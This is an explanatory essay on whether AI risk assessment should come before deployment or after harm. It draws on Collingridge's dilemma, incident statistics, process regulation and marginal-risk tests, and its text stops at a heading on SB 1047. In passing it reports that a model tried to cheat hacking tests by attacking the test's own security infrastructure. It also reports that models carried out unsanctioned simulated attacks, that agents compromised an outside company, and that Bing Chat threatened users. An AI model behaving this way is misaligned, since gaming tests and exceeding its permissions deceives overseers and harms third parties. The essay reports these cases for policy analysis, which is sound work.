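# When AI risk assessment should begin: testing before deployment or responding to harm

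## What is the choice between early assessment and response to harm?

AI risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong with an AI system and estimating how likely and how bad it would be. People disagree about when it should begin. Some favor a proactive approach, which means acting before anyone has observed harm. They hold that developers must evaluate and measure risks before deploying a system, because incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) reveal the worst problems too late. Others favor a reactive approach, in which rules follow observed harm, because they consider many of the feared risks speculative.

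The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One difficulty is that a model that can find flaws in widely used software can help both engineers who want to repair them and criminals who want to break in through them. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions. The model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules.

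### Hazard, harm and risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. If a model writes a working attack on a hospital's software, that is a hazard. If someone uses the attack, the harm could include cancelled operations and stolen records. The same attack poses little risk to a hospital that has already repaired the flaw it exploits.

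An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. A more capable model can have a weaker tendency to misuse its skill, but a tendency measured in one setting is weak evidence about another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and that it was clearly more skilled than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the security infrastructure around the test. With production safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Four weeks later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

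Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances, as Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so its results describe what the models could do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

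### Three decisions about timing

Arguments about whether to act early or late often conflate three decisions: when to look for a risk, when to restrict a system, and when to compensate people for harm.

Assessment takes researchers' time and computing power, and sometimes causes a delay, but it takes nothing away from users unless someone acts on the result. Users do lose something under a restriction, such as a postponed release, limited access or a ban. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged this tradeoff: limiting Astra's cyber capabilities would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses.

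Compensation can only follow harm, but a legislature can decide in advance who will pay it, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for risks early. Who pays for harm from AI remains unsettled. Bengio and colleagues note that victims can already sue under existing law but may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when model developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed to it.

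Someone can favour early measurement but late restriction, and several AI companies have adopted roughly that combination. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company measures dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment, and ties safeguards to capability thresholds. This is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated test result appears. Conversely, a legislature that bans a use of AI outright restricts early and may measure nothing. Another person might oppose any test requirement before release and still want strict liability afterwards.

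Once a test result can trigger a restriction, two kinds of error matter: misses, where the test passes a dangerous system, and false alarms, where it flags a safe one. For a given test, a stricter pass mark reduces misses but increases false alarms. The automatic monitors that check a model in use can make the same errors. OpenAI expects Astra's monitors to stop some legitimate tasks, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

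### A model's life, from planning to use

At the planning stage, no model exists yet, but an assessor can study trends and work out how an attacker might use a more capable system. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that the length of task models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models then exceeded the projections. A developer can use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for, but their margin of error is wide.

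During **pretraining**, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can inspect the data beforehand and remove dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. During the run, developers can test checkpoints, saved versions of the unfinished model. These checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so a low score on a hacking task may be weak evidence about what the finished product can do.

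In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. This shapes how the model behaves, so tests of its tendencies start to be informative, as well as tests of its capabilities. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after a few days of evaluations it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements. It acted because it could not rule out the danger, a standard that produces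 more false alarms but fewer misses. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

During **internal deployment**, the developer's own staff use the model, before or without a public release. Assessors can now examine its behaviour on the company's own work, but the model can already do damage if it acts outside its instructions. OpenAI required Astra to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

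**Release.** By this point the developer has added filters, monitors and access rules, and an assessor can test them together with the model. In OpenAI's "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for Sol. Outside evaluators can also run tests. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its easy challenges, which involve real software and hardware, rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

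**Use.** No one can observe who the users are and what they want until a model is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a report of November 2025 in which one AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. No laboratory test could have established that someone would do this. Even a company that begins assessing risk early continues after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for risk assessment, along with evaluations and outside research.

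### Collingridge's dilemma

Along this path, knowledge grows while the freedom to change course shrinks. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

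*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had developed with it, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. The obstacle is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, says that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control.

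Collingridge thought that people who decide about a new technology act in ignorance, unable even to list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that in practice this means keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding large sunk costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. It also means monitoring technologies that are already entrenched.

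The advice applies fairly easily to AI. A company can give a few testers access to a model's cyber functions through its own servers and withdraw that access the same day, but once it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies.

Collingridge conceded that flexibility takes resources, and Croy develops this into an objection. A developer cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors. To decide how much to spend, the developer needs some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be, but Collingridge had said that such foresight was unavailable. Croy responds by treating foresight as a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new in a sense, yet forecasters could say far more about its consequences than anyone could about those of the car in 1908. Similarly, the developers of a frontier model halfway through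 post-training cannot foresee its effects on society, but they can find out whether it breaks into a test network.

### The evidence dilemma and the precautionary principle

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems quickly become more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions" if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

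Collingridge described the early period as a time when change is easy but nobody knows which change to make. Bengio and colleagues add that a premature rule can itself do harm and become entrenched. They also trace some of the ignorance to developers, who know what data they used, which safety problems arose and how their models scored on internal tests, but keep much of this private. Nobody in 1908 was withholding the facts about smog, but a legislature that lacks the developers' evidence could try to obtain it.

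Rapid AI progress makes both errors more likely, because major legislation typically takes years and the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. In their survey, published in February 2026 and based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real cyberattack from start to finish. By early August, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not rule out critical capability in Astra. A minister who relied on the February text would have been badly out of date by then. In December the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts with safeguards off, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.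 A simulated network is, however, easier to attack than a defended one.

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is an older approach to decisions of this kind. In its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, anyone who wants to begin an activity that might cause such damage must first show that it is safe. Critics think few new technologies could meet that burden of proof.

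## Why not wait for incidents?

A legislature that rejects the precautionary principle can wait until an AI system hurts someone, then write a rule to address that harm. By then the harm would be real, and investigators would know something about its cause. Opponents of waiting make four arguments: some harm is permanent, some spreads before anyone can respond, some practices become too difficult to change, and the record of incidents is a misleading guide to the risks. Each argument depends on a different premise, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

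### Permanent harm

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) presents the strongest form of the argument from irreversibility. It defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because enough of them survived each disaster to change their habits. Bostrom called this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from extinction. He wanted people to anticipate these risks, take preventive action and accept the costs.

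The risk of irreversible harm rules out waiting for incidents only if the harm would be so widespread that nobody would be left in a position to learn from it. A death in a car crash is permanent, but the survivors can still build safer cars. There must also be some reason to think the harm could happen, since otherwise any story about extinction would justify any precaution.

Bostrom judges a risk by the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk then, because people had to decide with the knowledge they had. Waiting for an incident would have been an absurd way to settle the question. He accepts this much of the precautionary principle, but thinks that versions that assign the burden of proof can easily become too simplistic.

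### Harm that spreads too fast

Even harm that people could repair in principle may grow faster than they can notice it, agree on a remedy and apply it. Suppose losses from a new kind of AI fraud double every month and regulators need a year to act. By then the losses are about 4,000 times as large. If losses double once a year instead, they are only twice as large when regulators act, and waiting looks much more reasonable.

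Software can spread quickly. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program compromised 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day, and he could not stop it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Pollution has mostly been slower. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but regulation did catch up. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the pollution in the meantime without suddenly collapsing.

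The company that runs a model can often respond to harm sooner than a legislature can, so the argument from speed is weaker for a closely monitored service than for published weights. But a quick response also depends on the company's willingness to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes competitive pressure to release products quickly, and notes that people outside the companies bear many of the harms.

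### Entrenched practices

Collingridge's point about entrenchment applies even when harm is slow and reparable. A hospital that has rebuilt its records, rota and budget around one AI model will resist giving it up, whatever investigators later find. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that such resistance often succeeds because an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone.

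This argument depends on people knowing enough at the start to make a better choice than they would later. If they don't, they may entrench a bad rule instead of a bad technology. Entrenchment is also rarely complete. According to the same article, advocates of environmental controls often lost the first round or two, but their case improved as pollution grew and engineers demonstrated cheaper remedies. So the argument shows that waiting can allow years of avoidable harm, but not that late control fails.

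### What a million clean uses show

Supporters of waiting can point out that people have used a system many times without a disaster. We can partly calculate how reassuring that record is.

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in a single use. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

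(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large *n* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they must also ask how thoroughly anyone looked, because a side effect that occurred but went undetected would also be missing from the trial's records.

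After a million uses without a disaster, a company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three disasters per million uses. At that rate, a billion further uses would cause about 3,000 disasters. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a system that averages one disaster per million uses would still have a 37% chance of getting through its first million without any. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, a company would need about three billion uses without a disaster.

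A short record without failures is very weak evidence that a system is safe. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same calculation to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, and considers when an operator should let one act without approval. After ten trials without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be about one in four. Even an agent that fails only once in 200 actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

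**When the model changes**, an incident-free record may no longer apply. GPT-6 Astra was so much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol that a year without incidents from Sol would have been little evidence about Astra's safety. Smaller changes, such as a new tool or a higher spending limit, also matter. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that evaluators attach to each piece of evidence an expiry date and a record of the exact system they tested, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. A company would then not have to repeat every test, though nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. Supervision can change too. If a person approved each action during the incident-free period, the record measures the failure rate with that person present, and an operator who removes the person needs to know the rate without them.

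**When uses depend on one another**, *n* is smaller than the number of uses. If a thousand companies each run a different task a thousand times, and all the runs of a given task succeed or fail together, the million uses amount to only a thousand independent trials. The bound then rises from three per million to three per thousand. Attackers create a similar problem. Once someone publishes a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can use it that afternoon, and no number of earlier uses without incident would have predicted this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines such dependence in self-driving car software and finds that, under some starting assumptions, no number of test runs would let engineers claim any confidence in the target failure rate.

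### The incidents that nobody records

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster, which is reasonable for an explosion but not for many of the harms that AI might cause.

Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage. They therefore miss unreported cases and overrepresent those involving large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and describes a bias towards sudden, visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist could report.

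A raw count of incident reports is also hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that affect the count: how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a use causes harm. If reports double while use triples, and people report incidents as readily as before, harm per use has fallen by a third.

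They tried their method on conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The public AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each describing one suicide, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because a few of them summarised broader evidence, such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. Counting entries would show a sixfold increase and counting cases would show an increase of at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure measures how much the harm itself grew.

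Bias in the incident record can also exaggerate a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, notes that public attention to AI produces more incident reports, though it says under-reporting is probably the larger effect as AI becomes routine. A biased record therefore does not show that the unrecorded harms are large, but it is a reason to look for better evidence.

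### Casper and colleagues against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, build an argument about lawmaking on such gaps. They answer several people who wanted strong evidence before governments regulate AI:

- Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed the California safety bill SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it
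- the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that estimates of catastrophic risk from human-level AI are meaningless without past data
- the policy adviser Jacob Helberg, who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI
- the investor Martin Casado, who wanted to know the marginal risk first
- Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who in 2024 asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

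Casper and colleagues warn against treating this group as a single bloc. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to applying a high standard of proof to the rules that would produce that evidence.

They identify six biases in what researchers currently know. One is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Another is that researchers prefer to study what is easy to measure. They can train a model to stop insulting a group of people, but the model may still associate the group with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

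Harms without a precedent are easy to discount. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. By the calculation above, nine successful flights alone could not rule out a failure rate of 28%.

The other biases concern the people who do the research. Most come from a few countries and may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India. They tend to care about performance, which featured far more often than users' rights or ethical principles in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Many also depend on the industry. Most academic computer scientists have worked for a large technology company or received funding from one. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 researchers who signed the 2024 article had business ties that it did not disclose.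 Its authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing.

Those ties are a reason to check the 17 researchers' argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive on the narrower point that if companies control much of the evidence, a legislature may wait a long time for them to volunteer it.

### Process regulation

Their solution relies on the difference between **substantive regulation**, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and **process regulation**, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that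 produce information.

A government could, for example, require developers to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and mistakes would be serious if the government used it to decide which models to ban. Using it only to decide who must register limits the harm from a mistake to some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules, none of which presupposes that a particular risk is real.

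| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Public institution | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on use after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of those documents | Access for authorities, with redacted versions for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
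| Other sources of evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Most of the objectives on the list deliberately involve paperwork. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, since an engineer's worried email can help the other side in court. A company that investigates less may therefore be safer from lawsuits. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare the results, a company gains less by keeping quiet. By Casper and colleagues' count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the objectives, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one, establishing a government institute.

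One objection is that 15 duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is generally much less burdensome than a substantive restriction, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This reply is convincing for those three companies but less so for a small developer without a safety team, so much depends on where a law sets its threshold. Even if the companies already do the work, a law would probably let outsiders check it and prevent a company from quietly stopping.

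Critics also fear that information gathered under mild rules will lead to lawsuits and harsher rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can hurt the industry. But they argue that any harsher rule would come from policymakers persuaded by the evidence, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This reply is strong if the evidence is good, but weaker if a test produces many false alarms, because officials may then restrict harmless systems based on a number that looks scientific.

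### How far the two camps now agree

In the California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue that, as well as evidence from actual harm, policymakers should use historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system fail. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well AI researchers can predict harm. Physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, while current methods of evaluating AI are, in the report's words, "nascent and ad hoc". A prediction made before any harm occurs is only as reliable as the model or test behind it. Still, such predictions have succeeded in fields less exact than nuclear physics. For example, oil companies' own researchers forecast global warming decades ago.

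Casper and colleagues had criticised an article by 17 researchers. In July 2025 all 17, with three others, published a more detailed position. They still wanted policy to rest on credible evidence and focus on marginal risk, but they acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they asked governments to speed up the production of evidence. They wrote that developers should measure risks before deployment, and that policymakers should give them incentives to do so and to work with trusted outside testers. Both should publish the test conditions, including how much time and access the testers had and whether the developer paid them.

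The same researchers wanted governments to require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also recommended if-then protocols, because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The main remaining difference is that the 20 researchers would require disclosure but only encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let the law require both.

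People with very different expectations about AI also agree on some policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. They all want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They support one substantive restriction as well, which is that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

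The researchers do not say what should happen when a model fails an audit. They also disagree about how much protection other safeguards would offer if a highly capable system had the wrong goals. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect those safeguards to fail as AI surpasses human abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in them. These few researchers also do not represent Casado or members of Congress.

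### Measurement or restriction?

A process rule can become a restriction even if the required test stays the same. A rule that lets developers release a model once they have submitted a risk assessment produces information at a modest cost. But if an official must approve the assessment first, the official can block any model by doing nothing. Someone can accept Casper and colleagues' case for the first rule without accepting the second.

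The bias in incident records justifies measuring risks but nothing more, since not knowing whether a danger exists is not evidence that it does. Entrenchment also justifies preferring deployments that people can reverse, but it counts against detailed early rules too, because they are hard to repeal.

Harm that would be fast or irreversible can be a reason to restrict an AI system before an incident occurs. If harm could spread within a day, officials and companies need to decide beforehand who may shut a system down and on what evidence. If the harm would be permanent, a worrying test result can help prevent it only if someone has the power to act on that result. That power still needs limits. For example, a test showing that a model can break into well-defended hospital networks is a reason to restrict its hacking functions, but not to stop a clinic from using it to translate letters.

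## Are speculative AI risks overstated?

Some sceptics of early restriction think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented disaster. Others accept that the danger could be real, but think that precautions would cost too much or draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. New evidence can address the first objection more easily than the second.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. More observation is unlikely to settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan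 and Kapoor compare the asteroid to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and causes a disaster.

By this definition, a speculative risk is a good candidate for early measurement. Astronomers, for example, tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 while an impact was still only a possibility.

### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but there is no such group of past events for extinction by AI. People have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths instead, but none of these indicates whether anyone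 will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can sometimes do without precedents if they have a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

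Estimates of speculative AI risks rest on personal judgment, and those judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with a strong record in forecasting, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

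Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whose forecasts to trust, because mistakes about very rare events barely affect the usual scores. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Suppose they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and receive logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The 1% minimum would affect only about 1% of the second forecaster's forecasts, and the score for each only slightly, so the average gap in scores would be around 0.01², or one in ten thousand. Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3, and averaging out that variation would take on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million,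 forecasts.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. No one makes that many either, so the conclusion holds.

The argument is a good reason to distrust the figures, but it doesn't show whether the risk is large or small, and a government that ignores the figures must still decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of probabilities and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on the essay that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Teaching civil servants about AI would clearly do some good if the risk is negligible, but might achieve very little in a real emergency. The same reader noticed that uncertainty also undermines the essay's claim that restricting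 AI development would probably increase existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a moral premise, and someone who cares more about preventing deaths than about justifying restrictions could reject it while accepting all their claims about forecasting.

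### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed society over decades because people and organisations adapted slowly. They argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email to an employee usually lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a criminal trying to steal a password. If it refused all such requests, it would be useless to the marketer. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against the criminal whether or not a machine wrote the email.

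Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give such a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them as quickly as possible, they argue, its owner would switch it off. They treat deception, where a system behaves well only while people are testing it, as an important engineering problem that developers can address before and during use.

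Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a strategy of **resilience**, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They think some measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures are a gamble. Openly available models, for instance, would spread power and help defenders, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

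They reject **nonproliferation**, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The methods for building it are already widespread, and a country that relied on keeping models scarce would be badly exposed if someone stole or leaked one. They also agree with Marchant and Stevens, who study the governance of new technologies, that risk analysis and precaution work poorly for AI because its risks are hard to determine before deployment.

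This last claim is Kapoor and Narayanan's most direct challenge to early assessment, but they have not opposed all testing. In November 2025 they joined the call for independent audits during and at the end of training. In spring 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought they did. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rank voluntary evaluations before deployment low on this scale and think these could give defenders time to prepare.

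Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions such as licences for each new model would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because openly available models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They would rather put the effort into defending poorly protected schools, hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks.

But a few months may be valuable if a hospital can use them to repair its software. Resilience also takes time, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not good at the coordination it requires. If a country rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but doesn't fund it, the country is left without either form of protection.

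### Marginal risk as a test

A model that explains how to make a dangerous chemical sounds alarming, but if the same instructions are in every university library, the model may add little danger. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step test for models whose weights anyone can download. They worked through two examples:

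| Step | Finding flaws in software | Sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
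| 3. Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same tools in defenders' hands | Online platforms can remove the images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Real victims; people with no expertise can make images of a specific person |
| 5. Ease of new defences | AI helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Difficult, because many of the models run on a phone |
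| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and use them; attack does not gain a large advantage | Existing models will remain in circulation |
| Result in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not on its own demonstrate an increase in risk.

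Casado (2024) goes further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, arguing that governments should depart from existing rules for computer systems only once they understand AI's marginal risks. He also defines marginal risk more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made ordinary fraud three times as common would add a great deal of risk by the first definition but perhaps none by Casado's. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm where he is a partner, still held a similar position in January 2026. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, it wanted any new laws to define marginal risks clearly and target harms directly. The firm invests in AI companies, so it would benefit from lighter rules.

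How large a model's risk appears can depend on what the model is compared with. If a company compares each new model only with the previous one, each increase in risk may look small. But ten releases that each raise a risk by 20% multiply it by about six. A comparison with the world before any of these models would show the whole increase.

Asking about marginal risk helps assessors avoid blaming AI for dangers that already existed. Requiring evidence of marginal risk before an assessment begins works less well, because someone has to measure the risk before anyone can understand it. This is why Casper and colleagues want process rules first. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test leaves out the benefits of a release and cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of.

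### The veto of SB 1047

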